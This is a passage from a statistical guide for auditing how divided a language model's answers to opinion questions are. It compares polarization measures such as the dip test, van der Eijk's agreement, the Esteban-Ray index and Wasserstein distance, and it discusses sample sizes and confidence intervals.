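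Skewness and kurtosis don't depend on the units of the scale, so the coefficient doesn't measure how far apart the peaks are. In large samples it is 1 whenever the answers take exactly two values, whether those are the two poles or two neighbouring options, and regardless of the groups' relative sizes. If a model gives 199 neutral answers and one mildly left-wing answer, for example, the coefficient is 0.99. Without the left-wing answer it would be undefined, because skewness and kurtosis both involve dividing by the variance, which would be zero.

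The coefficient can also indicate two peaks where there is only one. *Good things peak in pairs* (Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues, 2013) gives an example of 100 values with a single peak near one end, which the coefficient classified as having two. The same error occurs when a model mostly agrees with one side. If the shares of its answers from one pole to the other are 80%, 12%, 5%, 2% and 1%, the coefficient is 0.79 in large samples, while the p=1 index is only 0.16. Even random answers on a five-point scale score 0.59, which is above the threshold because the threshold is based on a continuous scale.

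Pfister and colleagues note that the coefficient has no known probability distribution, so nobody can attach a proper significance test to it. They suggest using it together with the dip test, which Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, designed for the purpose. The test statistic is

$$D=\min_{G}\max_{x}|F(x)-G(x)|$$

Here *F*(*x*) is the share of answers at or below *x*, and *G* can be the cumulative curve of any distribution with a single peak. The software finds the *G* closest to *F* and reports the largest gap between them. Mächler's *Dip Test Distributions, P-values, and other Explorations* gives the maximum as 0.25, which the statistic reaches when the data form two equal spikes. The distance between the spikes doesn't affect this maximum either.

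To get a p-value, the software compares the dip with the dips of random samples from a continuous uniform distribution. According to *Comparison of scores for bimodality of gene expression distributions*, a dip above 0.037 is significant at the 5% level with 200 observations. *Quantifying Polarization* (2025) repeats the usual rule that a p-value below 0.05 indicates significant bimodality.

This rule fails badly on a five-point scale. The test counts a distribution as single-peaked only if it has no spikes except at its peak, but on a five-point scale every option in use is a spike. Suppose a model answers neutrally in 40% of draws, with 25% at each moderate position and 5% at each pole. A chart of these answers would show one peak, yet the dip is 0.125, more than three times the threshold for 200 answers. An auditor can fix the test by simulating p-values from single-peaked distributions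 on the same five options. A scale from 0 to 100 reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since models tend to answer in round numbers.

The test can also miss real groups. In an example from Maechler and Ringach's (2025) manual, *Hartigan's Dip Test Statistic for Unimodality*, the result is usually not significant for two groups of 50 whose centres are three standard deviations apart. The threshold for significance shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, so a large enough sample makes even a slight second peak significant. The p-value is therefore evidence about whether a second peak exists, but it doesn't measure how divided the answers are.

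### Van der Eijk's layers

Cees van der Eijk designed his measure of agreement, published in 2001, for rating scales with a few ordered options. It splits a distribution into flat layers, scores each layer, and averages the scores. Ruedin (2023) explains the procedure in *An Introduction to the R Package Agrmt*.

Take the model that is neutral in half of its draws and at each pole in a quarter. With 100 draws, the bottom layer has 25 answers at pole 0, 25 at neutral and 25 at pole 1. The other 25 neutral answers form a second layer. For a layer that uses *S* of the *K* options, agreement is

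$$A=\left(1-\frac{S-1}{K-1}\right)\frac{(K-2)T_1-(K-1)T_2}{(K-2)(T_1+T_2)}$$

$T_1$ and $T_2$ both count sets of three options, in order, of which the layer uses exactly two. $T_2$ counts the sets where the unused option lies between the used ones, and $T_1$ counts the sets where it lies outside them. If there are no such sets, the fraction is 1.

In the bottom layer, $T_1$ is 2 and $T_2$ is 4, which gives an agreement of −0.28. The second layer uses a single option, so its agreement is 1. Weighting the layers by their 75 and 25 answers gives an overall agreement, *A*, of 0.04. Ruedin's package calculates polarization as (1 − *A*)/2, which gives 0.48.

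Random answers score 0.5 on this measure whenever there are at least three options. This is an advantage over the p=1 index, whose random score changes with the number of options. Other scores are harder to interpret. An even split between the two moderate positions scores 0.42, as does an even split between one pole and neutral, although only the first split has answers on both sides. The p=1 index has the same weakness, but its meaning is simpler.

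### Counting pairs of answers

The Esteban-Ray index comes from economics. Ray and Esteban (1994), in *On the Measurement of Polarization*, call a society polarized if its members form clusters that are similar on the inside and very different from one another. In their theory, people feel antagonism toward those who are far away from them, and feel it more strongly if their own group is large. Gestefeld, Lorenz and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing attitude distributions to characterize attitude polarization in Europe*, rescale the index so that an even split between the poles scores 1:

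$$ER_\alpha=2^{1+\alpha}\sum_{i,j}p_i^{1+\alpha}\,p_j\,|x_i-x_j|$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers at point $x_i$. When α is 0, the index is twice the average distance between two random answers. A higher α gives more weight to large groups. At α = 1, for example, a disagreement between two answers counts only if a third random answer matches one of them.

Ray and Esteban allow α to go up to about 1.6, and the choice can reverse a ranking:

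| Model | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Half neutral, a quarter at each pole | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Lopsided extremist | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Half at each moderate position | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The random model goes from the most divided of the four to the least. Gestefeld and colleagues found a similar reversal with three stylized distributions. They report that Esteban and Ray later narrowed the range of α to between 0.25 and 1, which still allows large changes. *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization* (2025) attributes some of the index's counter-intuitive rankings to the original theory's unnecessary assumption that individuals are infinitely divisible, and derives a broader family of indices without it.

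The case for setting α above 0 is weak for a language model. A person may hold a view more strongly because many others share it, but a sampled answer isn't affected by how many other samples agree with it.

Koudenburg, Kiers and Kashima (2021), in *A New Opinion Polarization Index Developed by Integrating Expert Judgments*, also count pairs, but only those with answers on opposite sides of neutral. On a five-point scale their index is

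$$P=1.07f_2+1.35f_3+1.98f_4$$

where $f_2$ is the percentage of all pairs that combine the two moderate positions, $f_3$ the percentage that combine a moderate position with the opposite pole, and $f_4$ the percentage that combine the two poles. The result runs from 0 to 100.

They use two distributions to show why they ignore pairs on the same side. The first, in percentages from one pole to the other, is 40, 11, 28, 19 and 2, and they think few people would call it polarized. The second is 7, 38, 8, 37 and 10, which looks like two camps. The p=1 index barely distinguishes them, at 0.56 and 0.55, and the rescaled variance rates the first as slightly more polarized, at 0.38 to 0.36. The Opinion Polarization Index is 29 for the first and 51 for the second.

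An auditor can get much the same contrast from figures recommended in the last section. Subtracting |2μ − 1| from the midpoint-centred index gives the part of the lean that the mean doesn't show, which is 0.23 for the first distribution and 0.52 for the second.

### What 58 experts counted as polarized

The weights in the Opinion Polarization Index come from a survey of researchers. Koudenburg and colleagues invited 294 researchers who had published papers on polarization, and 60 took part, 47 of them political scientists. Each rated charts of 15 opinion distributions from 0 (not at all polarized) to 100 (completely polarized). Koudenburg's team excluded two respondents who had probably misunderstood the task. One had rated every chart between 0 and 4, and the other's ratings ran opposite to nearly everyone else's.

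Before the rating began, the experts saw three examples with the scores filled in. A population entirely at one pole scored 0, as did one that was entirely neutral, and an even split between the poles scored 100. We therefore can't tell from the ratings whether the experts would have chosen those endpoints themselves. When asked what they had looked for, 77% mentioned clustering, 43% extreme positions, 39% distance between opinions and 16% groups of equal size.

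Koudenburg and colleagues chose the weights that best reproduced the average ratings, then compared the index's fit with that of existing measures. The error below is the root mean squared error, roughly the typical difference between the predicted and actual average ratings, in points out of 100.

| Measure | Error |
|---|---|
| Opinion Polarization Index, on the distributions used to fit it | 7.57 |
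| Opinion Polarization Index, cross-validated | 9.56 |
| Van der Eijk's polarization | 11.44 |
| Esteban-Ray, α = 1 | 14.30 |
| Standard deviation, as a percentage of its maximum | 27.92 |

The fair comparison uses the cross-validated figure. To calculate it, the researchers left out one distribution at a time, refitted the weights to the other 14, and predicted the rating of the one left out. The new index still came first, but its lead over van der Eijk's measure shrank from about four points to two. It also had an advantage because its weights were fitted to the same experts' ratings, while van der Eijk's measure had no weights to adjust. The study did not test the Wasserstein index, so it provides no evidence of how well that index would match expert judgment.

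The other errors partly reflect the units of measurement. The standard deviation's error came mostly from scoring low and moderate polarization too high. The variance would probably have had a much smaller error, because squaring the standard deviation lowers those scores the most. The Esteban-Ray index had an error of 96.22 at α = 0, largely because the software's scores ran from 61 to 190 while the experts' scale stopped at 100.

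The weights also depend heavily on individual distributions. When the researchers left out the two-camp example above, the weight on pairs of opposite moderate answers fell from 1.07 to 0.63, and the weight on pairs three points apart rose from 1.35 to 1.57. With the new weights, a model that splits evenly between the moderate positions scores 32 instead of 54. A model that answers at random still scores 46, so leaving out one of the 15 distributions reverses which model scores higher.

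### The six models on every measure

The next table gives scores for the six models from the last section. The bimodality coefficient is the large-sample value, and the dip is calculated from the exact percentages.

| Model | Index, p=1 | Variance × 4 | Bimodality coefficient | Dip (maximum 0.25) | Van der Eijk | Esteban-Ray, α = 1 | Opinion Polarization Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always neutral | 0.00 | 0.00 | undefined | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
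| Half at each pole | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100 |
| Half neutral, a quarter at each pole | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 25 |
| Half at each moderate position | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 54 |
| Random | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 46 |
| Lopsided extremist | 0.40 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 64 |

Apart from the undefined coefficient, all the measures agree on the neutral model and the model that splits evenly between the poles, but they differ on almost all the cases in between.

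The p=1 index, the variance and van der Eijk's measure all rate random answers as more divided than an even split between moderate positions. The other four measures reverse this order because they test for groups of answers or give weight to them. For a chatbot, the p=1 index's order is easier to defend, because two users who send the same prompt get answers 0.4 apart on average from a model that answers at random, compared with 0.25 from one that splits evenly between moderate positions.

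The model that is neutral half the time scores 25 on the Opinion Polarization Index, less than half the score of the moderate split. The index ignores every pair that includes a neutral answer, and only one in eight of this model's pairs combines opposite poles. In the moderate split, half of all pairs are on opposite sides. The variance is higher for the first model than for the moderate split. This makes variance the better guide for a chatbot, because only the first model gives extreme answers.

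The lopsided extremist is second only to the even split between the poles on the variance, the Esteban-Ray index and the Opinion Polarization Index, but it has the lowest score above zero on the p=1 index and van der Eijk's measure. If a share *s* of answers is at the less common pole and the rest are at the other, the p=1 index is 2*s*, while the other three measures reduce to

$$4s(1-s)$$

This is twice the chance that two randomly chosen answers contradict each other. When *s* is 0.2, it is 0.64 instead of 0.4. Both formulas increase until the split is even, so they rank models that answer only at the two poles in the same order. The rankings can differ only when such a model is compared with one that also gives moderate or neutral answers.

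These reversals may matter more for models than for people. Gestefeld and colleagues compared measures on 4,155 distributions from the European Social Survey, all on 11-point scales. The Esteban-Ray index at α = 0 correlated at 0.99 with the standard deviation and 0.96 with van der Eijk's measure, but only 0.39 with the same index at α = 1. The average distance from the median, which is half the p=1 index, correlated almost perfectly with the average distance from the mean, which correlated at 0.99 with the Esteban-Ray index at α = 0. The p=1 index and the standard deviation would therefore give nearly the same ranking on surveys of people.

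But human opinion on those scales was usually messy, with as many as five peaks. None of the 4,155 distributions came close to being uniform, evenly split between two points or split 90 to 10 between the poles. A language model can easily concentrate its answers on one or two options, and in those cases the measures give different results.

### Distance to a human survey

Comparison with human survey answers is the commonest use of the Wasserstein distance in research on language models. For a scale with *m* points numbered from 1 to *m*, the usual score for one question is

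$$\hat{W}_1=\frac{W_1(\text{model},\text{people})}{m-1}$$

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if all the people are at one pole and all the model's answers are at the other.

A low score means the model's answers resemble a population's, so they are divided only if the population's are. The next table includes two constructed publics. From one pole to the other, the divided public has shares of 30%, 15%, 10%, 15% and 30%, and the mostly neutral public has shares of 5%, 15%, 60%, 15% and 5%.

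| Model | Distance to the divided public | Distance to the mostly neutral public | Index, p=1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always neutral | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.00 |
| Half at each pole | 0.125 | 0.375 | 1.00 |
| Random | 0.075 | 0.175 | 0.60 |

The neutral model and the pole-splitting model swap scores when the public changes, even though their own answers stay the same. The two kinds of measurement coincide only if half of the public is at each pole, because the survey then matches the index's reference distribution.

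A model's answers can be far from people's answers without being very divided. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* asked Bielik-11B, a Polish model, how important God is on a scale from 1 to 10, and told it to answer as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. The model answered 5 in 90% of draws, while 37% of the real men in that group answered 10. The distance between the two sets of answers was 0.365, a large mismatch. But the model was hardly divided. With 90% of its answers at a single point, its p=1 index can't be higher than 0.11.

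A uniform distribution, which gives every option the same probability, has a fairly high bipolarization index but can still be closer to a group's real answers than a language model is. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict how 22 groups of Americans answer opinion polls. The uniform distribution's average distance from the groups' real answers was 0.178. Llama 3 70B, an older model, averaged 0.209 when the researchers told it to answer as if it belonged to the group. Training reduced its distance to 0.094, compared with 0.031 between a random sample of the real respondents and the full group.

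Suh and colleagues want to forecast polls, so distance to the public is the right measure for them. It would also suit an auditor who thinks a model should give each answer as often as the public does. An auditor who wants to know whether two users get opposite answers doesn't need a human survey.

### Which measures to report together

In *How to Measure Agreement, Consensus, and Polarization in Ordinal Data*, Aeppli and Ruedin (2022) compared many of these measures and found that the choice of measure can change a study's conclusions. They recommend using several and looking at a chart of the distribution.

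Three measures, reported alongside the mean bias score, are enough for most audits: the median-centred p=1 index, the midpoint-centred p=1 index and the rescaled variance. Of these figures, only the variance distinguishes the moderate split from the model that is neutral half the time. It works on any numerical scale and needs no weights from a survey of experts.

An auditor who publishes the variance has little need to report the p=2 index, because readers can compute it from the variance, the mean and the p=1 index. The Opinion Polarization Index is worth adding if the auditor has used a five-point scale and wants to compare a model with published work on public opinion. The dip test is useful only as a check for separate groups, with p-values simulated for the scale in use.

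## Choosing how many answers to draw

In small samples, the bipolarization index is least accurate for a model that splits its answers evenly between the poles, which is the kind an auditor most wants to catch. Such a model has a true index of 1, but an auditor who draws ten answers from it will get 0.75 on average at p=1 and 0.58 at p=2.

### Why small samples hide division

Suppose an auditor sends one exact prompt *n* times, each time in a new conversation, so that the draws are independent. (Draws spread over several wordings also differ because of the wording.) If the model picks each pole with probability one half, the draws are like tosses of a fair coin. Let *K* be the number of answers at pole 1. The two versions of the index are then

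$$I_1=1-\frac{|2K-n|}{n},\qquad I_2=1-\sqrt{\frac{|2K-n|}{n}}$$

where |2*K* − *n*| is the gap between the number of answers at one pole and the number at the other. The index is 1 only if the gap is zero, and chance rarely produces a perfect tie. In 100 draws it does so 8% of the time. The average gap is eight answers, as in a split of 54 to 46. That split gives 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 at p=1, but only 1 − √0.08 = 0.72 at p=2, because the square root of a small fraction is much larger than the fraction itself.

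With five draws, the probabilities of 5 to 0, 4 to 1 and 3 to 2 splits are 1/16, 5/16 and 10/16. The p=1 index for these splits is 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which averages 0.625 when weighted by probability. The p=2 index is 0, 0.23 and 0.55, which averages 0.42. For an even number of draws, the average p=1 index is exactly 1 minus the probability of a tie. The next table gives the averages for larger samples.

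| Draws | Average $I_1$ | Average $I_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

At p=2, the auditor needs 10,000 draws to get as close to the true value as 100 draws get at p=1. A theorem by Sommerfeld and Munk (2016), in *Inference for empirical Wasserstein distances on finite spaces*, explains the difference. If the true distribution equals the reference distribution, the error in the Wasserstein distance shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/(2p)}$. For a model that splits evenly between the poles, this leads to

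$$E[I_1]\approx 1-\frac{0.80}{n^{1/2}},\qquad E[I_2]\approx 1-\frac{0.82}{n^{1/4}}$$

Halving the shortfall therefore takes four times as many draws at p=1 and sixteen times as many at p=2. Sommerfeld and Munk mention this faster rate as a reason to prefer p=1, but add that other features of the distribution often outweighed it in their experiments, which used data on two-dimensional grids. With answers at two poles, the constants 0.80 and 0.82 are nearly equal, so the faster rate makes p=1 the better choice.

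The size of the bias depends on the model. At p=1, Leik's formula adds up the smaller of $F_k$ and $1-F_k$ for each point on the scale, where $F_k$ is the share of answers at or below that point. Chance errors in $F_k$ average out to zero, but when the true share is one half, an error in either direction makes the smaller share too low. When the true share is far from one half, the errors still nearly cancel out. The p=1 index is therefore never too high on average, and it is much too low only for models whose answers divide nearly in half.

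The lopsided extremist, whose answers split 80 to 20 between the poles, has a true p=1 index of 0.4, and its index from ten draws averages 0.397, so an auditor can't fix the bias by adding 0.25 to every score from ten draws. Small samples also make models look more alike. The even splitter and the lopsided extremist have true scores of 1 and 0.4, but with five draws they average 0.625 and 0.37.

Refusals can create the same problem without the auditor noticing. Suppose two models split their answers evenly between the poles, but the second refuses 60% of the time. After 25 requests to each, the first has 25 usable answers and an average index of 0.84, while the second has about ten and an average of about 0.75. The auditor should keep drawing until both models have given the same number of usable answers.

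### Why more questions do not help

If an auditor draws ten answers to each of 100 questions, computes the index for each question and averages the results, a model that splits evenly on every question will average about 0.75 instead of 1, even with 1,000 answers in total. Averaging cancels errors when they are too high as often as they are too low, but here each question's index is either correct or too low.

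Adding more questions makes the problem harder to see. The p=1 index from ten draws has a standard deviation of 0.20, so the average over 100 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 0.04. For a model whose true index is 1 on every question, the auditor would report roughly 0.75 with that margin. With 1,000 questions, the margin would fall to 0.012, but the reported index would still be roughly 0.75.

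Pooling the 1,000 answers before computing the index would make the sample large enough, but it would also mix division within questions with division between them. The rescaled variance offers a better solution because an exact correction for it exists. For the even splitter, the average of 4*V* over many samples is 1 − 1/*n*. Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* removes the bias:

$$4V_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{4}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

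This is the usual correction from introductory statistics, and it works for every response distribution. With ten draws per question, the even splitter's corrected scores average exactly 1. A single score can exceed 1 (a tie in ten draws gives 1.11). Cutting such scores off at 1 before averaging would bring the bias back, so the auditor should average them unchanged.

The midpoint-centred index at p=1 needs no correction because it is based on an ordinary average, which is unbiased in samples of any size. For a model that answers only at the poles, the index is 1 even with a single draw. But it measures how extreme the answers are, not how divided they are. Subtracting |2μ − 1| removes the extremity already reflected in the mean, but it also reintroduces the bias, because for answers at the poles the result is identical to $I_1$.

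### The published confidence interval

A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true index. Lee and Sobel take theirs from Sommerfeld (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance on Finite Spaces*, a doctoral thesis that extends the work with Munk. The interval for the distance is

$$W_p\pm\frac{z}{p\sqrt{n}}\,W_p^{\,1-p}\,\sigma$$

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The number σ is a standard deviation that comes from the solution of the transport problem. At p=1 it is simply the standard deviation of the answers' distances from their median, *m*. In terms of the mean μ, the variance *V* and the average distance from the median *d*, the interval for the index becomes

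$$I_1\pm\frac{2z}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{V+(\mu-m)^2-d^2}$$

For the twenty answers in Lee's manual, the square root is 0.169 and the interval around the index of 0.66 runs from 0.51 to 0.81.

The formula that Lee and Sobel print for the index's interval almost certainly contains a misprint. Their definition of the index divides the distance by $\max(q^{1/p},(1-q)^{1/p})$, but the printed interval multiplies by it. With half the answers going to each pole (*q* = 1/2), this quantity is 1/2 at p=1, so the definition doubles the distance and the printed interval halves it. For Lee's twenty answers, the printed formula gives an interval from 0.88 to 0.95, which doesn't contain the index. A missing exponent of −1 would explain the whole discrepancy. The misprint may not affect the software. Lee's package returns the lower bound, the estimate and the upper bound together, so users can easily check that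 the estimate lies between the bounds.

### When the interval fails

The interval requires "non-degeneracy", meaning that no group of answer options contains exactly the same share of the draws as a group of points in the reference distribution. The reference has half its mass at each pole, so the condition fails whenever some group of options contains exactly half of the draws.

Lee's example breaks this rule, because ten of the twenty answers are at 30 or below and the other ten are at 50 or above. Any point between 30 and 50 can then serve as the median, and the software's choice among them is arbitrary. The index is 0.66 whichever point it uses, but σ changes, and so does the margin of error. The margin is 0.20 with the median at 30 and 0.13 with the median at 47.5.

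An odd number of draws prevents exact ties, but the formula is still unreliable when the model's true split is even. At p=2, the formula divides by the distance, which approaches zero as the sample approaches an even split and equals zero at a tie. The margin of error is 0.35 for a sample of 54 to 46 and 0.69 for a sample of 51 to 49.

In an exact calculation for 100 draws from a model that splits its answers evenly, the nominal 95% interval contains the true index in 94% of samples at p=1. At p=2, it does so in only 63%, even if ties count as successes. A 55 to 45 split is enough for the p=2 interval to exclude the true value, and chance produces a gap at least that large more than a third of the time.

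The bootstrap is a common alternative. The auditor draws a new sample of *n* answers from the *n* observed ones, with replacement, and recomputes the index. The auditor repeats this several thousand times and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Lee's package offers a refined version of this method, with 5,000 repetitions by default.

Sommerfeld and Munk show that the ordinary bootstrap fails for the Wasserstein distance, even with unlimited data. The bootstrap requires a statistic that changes smoothly with the shares, but the p=1 index has a sharp peak at an even split, because moving the shares in either direction lowers it. If the true split is even and the observed split is 54 to 46, the resamples centre on 54 to 46, and many are more lopsided. Their average index is 0.90, which is further from the true value than the original 0.92.

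If a model splits its answers evenly, its true index is 1. With 100 draws from such a model, the simple bootstrap interval contains the true index in 87% of samples, those in which more than 2.5% of the resamples are exact ties. With 101 draws, a tie is impossible, so the interval never reaches 1. Lee's version adjusts for bias and skewness but uses the same resamples, so there is little reason to expect it to solve the problem. The ordinary bootstrap works well in large samples when a model's answers are clearly away from an even split.

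Resampling fewer than *n* answers each time solves the problem in theory, provided that the number resampled, as a fraction of *n*, approaches zero as *n* grows. Sommerfeld and Munk leave open how large that number should be in practice.

### Intervals for small samples

Both methods can also understate uncertainty in small samples. If all ten answers are neutral, every bootstrap resample is identical and σ is zero, so both intervals run from 0 to 0, even though ten neutral answers don't prove that the model is never divided.

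Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, studied this problem for tests in which each answer passes or fails. They simulated results for tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and checked how often the intervals contained the true pass rate. Intervals based on the normal distribution contained it too rarely, as did bootstrap intervals. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals based on the normal distribution contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval, an older formula designed for proportions, and a simple Bayesian method both came close to the intended rate, even in small samples.

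If *k* of *n* answers fall in a category and $\hat{p}=k/n$, the Wilson interval for the true share is

$$\frac{\hat{p}+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For a model that answers only at the poles, the auditor can convert this into an interval for the index. After a split of 54 to 46, the true share at the more common pole could be anywhere from 44% to 63%. The p=1 index is 1 at a share of 50% and 0.73 at 63%, so it could be anywhere from 0.73 to 1. After a split of 7 to 3, the share could be between 40% and 89%, and the index between 0.22 and 1. The auditor therefore learns very little from ten draws about how divided a model is on one question. Even if all ten answers are neutral, the Wilson interval allows up to 28% of the model's answers to be something else.

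With five answer options, the index depends on more than one share. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods for statistics that, like this index, aren't simple averages. The auditor starts with a prior, simulates many sets of shares that fit both the prior and the data, and computes the index for each set. But the usual uniform prior acts like one extra answer at each of the five points. These extra answers alone would put the estimated index at about 0.2 after ten neutral answers and about 0.03 after 100.

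### Finding rare extreme answers

A model that is neutral in 95% of its draws and goes to a pole in the other 5% has a p=1 index of only 0.05. If the extreme answers matter, the auditor should look for them directly. When a model gives a certain kind of answer with probability *r*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* draws is

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

If a model gives an answer 5% of the time, an auditor needs 59 draws to have more than a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. It takes 29 draws for an answer with a probability of 10%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, the number of draws needed is about three divided by the answer's probability.

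Seeing extreme answers on both sides takes more draws. If a model gives an answer at each pole in 5% of its draws and is otherwise neutral, the auditor needs 72 draws for a 95% chance of seeing both poles. Measuring how common an extreme answer is takes many more draws than seeing it once. If 3 of 59 answers are extreme, the Wilson interval for the true rate runs from 2% to 14%.

By the same formula, a model that gives no extreme answer in 100 draws could still give one about 3% of the time. At that rate, a chatbot asked the question a million times would give 30,000 extreme answers. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that safety tests can miss rare behaviours for the same reason, since they use hundreds or thousands of queries to assess models that process billions a day. They found that many queries have a small chance of triggering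 an unwanted behaviour, which sampling one answer per query would usually miss.

Repeated sampling requires many draws at such low rates, so Jones and colleagues relied mainly on the probabilities that models assign to particular outputs. An auditor who uses multiple-choice questions and can see the option probabilities could do the same. If a model gives the most extreme option a probability of 0.2%, the auditor may learn this from one request instead of about 1,500 draws.

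### What researchers do now

Current studies of simulated survey respondents often use few draws. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) ran each simulated person twice in each prompt format to see how much the answers varied by chance. *Beyond Averages* (2026), a study of shopping decisions, took five draws for each of 52 shoppers under each of 12 promotions. Peng and colleagues asked each political question ten times, and Gong and colleagues asked each one twenty times.

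These numbers can be enough for the studies' own purposes. *Beyond Averages* pooled its five runs to compare groups of simulated shoppers with real ones, so each distribution had far more than five answers. But if a model alternated between extremes, an auditor who computed the p=1 index separately for each set of five answers would get 0.625 on average.

Some of the draws in *Beyond Averages* were also less independent than the totals suggest. When the models reasoned before answering, the researchers generated one piece of reasoning per shopper in each run and reused it for all 12 promotions. This kept the shopper's background consistent, as intended. In a political audit, reusing the reasoning could make all 12 answers lean left because of a single chance draw.

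*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* used 100 queries for each of its 63 demographic profiles, a much better basis for measuring a distribution. It gave confidence intervals for the distance between the model's answers and people's, but resampled only the human answers, treating the model's as "a fixed experimental quantity".

That is hard to justify, because the temperature was 0.7 and another 100 queries would have produced somewhat different answers. The omission probably had little effect on the results for a model like Bielik, which gave the same answer in 90% of draws for one profile. It would matter more for a divided model. If a model splits evenly between the two ends of a scale, its share at either end will be off by four percentage points on average in 100 draws. That can move the distance by 0.04, and the study's intervals for the largest groups were less than 0.05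 wide.

### Comparing two users or two models

Sampling error makes a single model look less divided than it is, but it exaggerates the difference between two sets of answers. Suppose a model splits its answers evenly between the two poles, whether the user is left-wing or right-wing. The true Wasserstein distance between the two response distributions is 0, but the measured distance at p=1 averages 0.18 with ten draws for each kind of user and 0.06 with 100. An auditor who took these figures at face value would wrongly report sycophancy.

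A permutation test checks whether the distance between the answers given to two kinds of user is larger than chance would likely produce. The auditor pools the two sets of answers, splits them at random into two new sets of the original sizes, and computes the distance between the new sets. Repeating this a few thousand times shows what distances to expect if the kind of user makes no difference. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled distances are at least as large as the real one, the auditor has reasonable evidence that the model treats the two kinds of user differently. *Optimal Transport Based Testing* (2025) discusses permutation and bootstrap tests for the Wasserstein distance.

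Developers who choose settings by minimizing the average distance between two finite samples can end up with the wrong settings, even when the right ones are available, as Jang and Noh (2026) prove in *On the Finite-Sample Bias of Minimizing Expected Wasserstein Loss Between Empirical Distributions*.

### How many draws to take

Small-sample bias is another reason to make the p=1 index the default. The best guard against misreading the index is to simulate thousands of samples of the same size from an even splitter and from a model that answers at random, then report the average index for each beside the real result. With ten draws on a five-point scale, the even splitter averages 0.75 and the random model 0.55, so a measured index of 0.6 is consistent with either. The even splitter's answers split 7 to 3, which gives an index of exactly 0.6, in 23% of samples.

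The next table lists suggested numbers of usable answers to one exact prompt, excluding refusals, for common purposes. The margins of error are for 95% intervals in the worst case, when most answers are at the poles.

| Purpose | Draws | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging division over many questions | 10 per question | Unbiased with the corrected variance, but too noisy to report for single questions |
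| Screening questions for a nearly even split between the poles | 20 | An even splitter gets a p=1 index of at least 0.6 in 96% of samples |
| Reporting the p=1 index for one prompt | 100 | Margin of error up to 0.2 |
| Reporting it more precisely | 400 | Margin of error up to 0.1 |
| Comparing two models' p=1 indexes | 800 each | Margin of error up to 0.1 for the difference |
| Finding an answer that appears in 5% of draws | 59 | 95% chance of seeing it at least once |
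| Finding an answer that appears in 1% of draws | 299 | 95% chance of seeing it at least once |
| Reporting the p=2 index | Over 1,000 | An even splitter still averages only 0.85 at 1,000 |

Twenty draws will miss some uneven splits. If a model gives one pole in 90% of draws and the other in 10%, twenty draws have a 12% chance of containing only the common answer.

An auditor with a limited budget can draw twenty answers to every question, then 400 new ones to each question that looks divided. The second stage should use only the new answers. Some questions will have reached it partly because their first twenty answers looked unusually divided by chance, so including those answers would overstate the final index.

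## Choosing prompts, option orders, languages and temperature

The sample sizes in the last section are for one exact prompt. Even thousands of draws from that prompt can't show how the model would answer if the auditor reworded the question, reordered the options, translated the prompt or changed the temperature. Some of these choices can also make a model look divided when it isn't.

### Asking one questionnaire 300 ways

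*Navigating the digital spectrum* is the most thorough test of these choices. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues gave the Political Compass questionnaire to eight open-weight models, four from Google's Gemma 3 family and four from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family. The models had between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The questionnaire has 62 statements with four answer options each, and it places a respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Both axes run from −10 to +10.

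The researchers varied the language (14 options), the introductory text (six), the wording of the instruction (five), and whether the statement or the options came first. They also varied the letters or numbers that labelled the options, the order of options and labels, and the length and wording of any political role the model had to play. Testing every combination would have required 134,400 versions of each statement, so they used Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads a limited number of combinations evenly over the settings of every factor. They ran 300 combinations for every model, every role and each of three levels of numerical precision, so each language came up about 21 times per set of 300. The design measures each factor's own effect well, but can't identify every interaction between factors.

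In the main experiment, the researchers read the probabilities of the four options directly from the model, so they needed no repeated draws. They then split the variance of a model's coordinate *C* into two parts, where *s* is one way of asking:

$$\operatorname{Var}(C)=\mathbb{E}_s\big[\operatorname{Var}(C\mid s)\big]+\operatorname{Var}_s\big(\mathbb{E}[C\mid s]\big)$$

The first part is how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same, averaged over all prompts. The second is how much the expected answer changes from one prompt to another. These parts correspond to division between draws and division between prompts, and an auditor can apply the same split to the stance scores for a single question. The next table shows this split for three constructed models that answer only at the poles, with the variances multiplied by 4 as before.

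| Model | Answers at pole 1, first wording | Answers at pole 1, second wording | Variance within wordings | Variance between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
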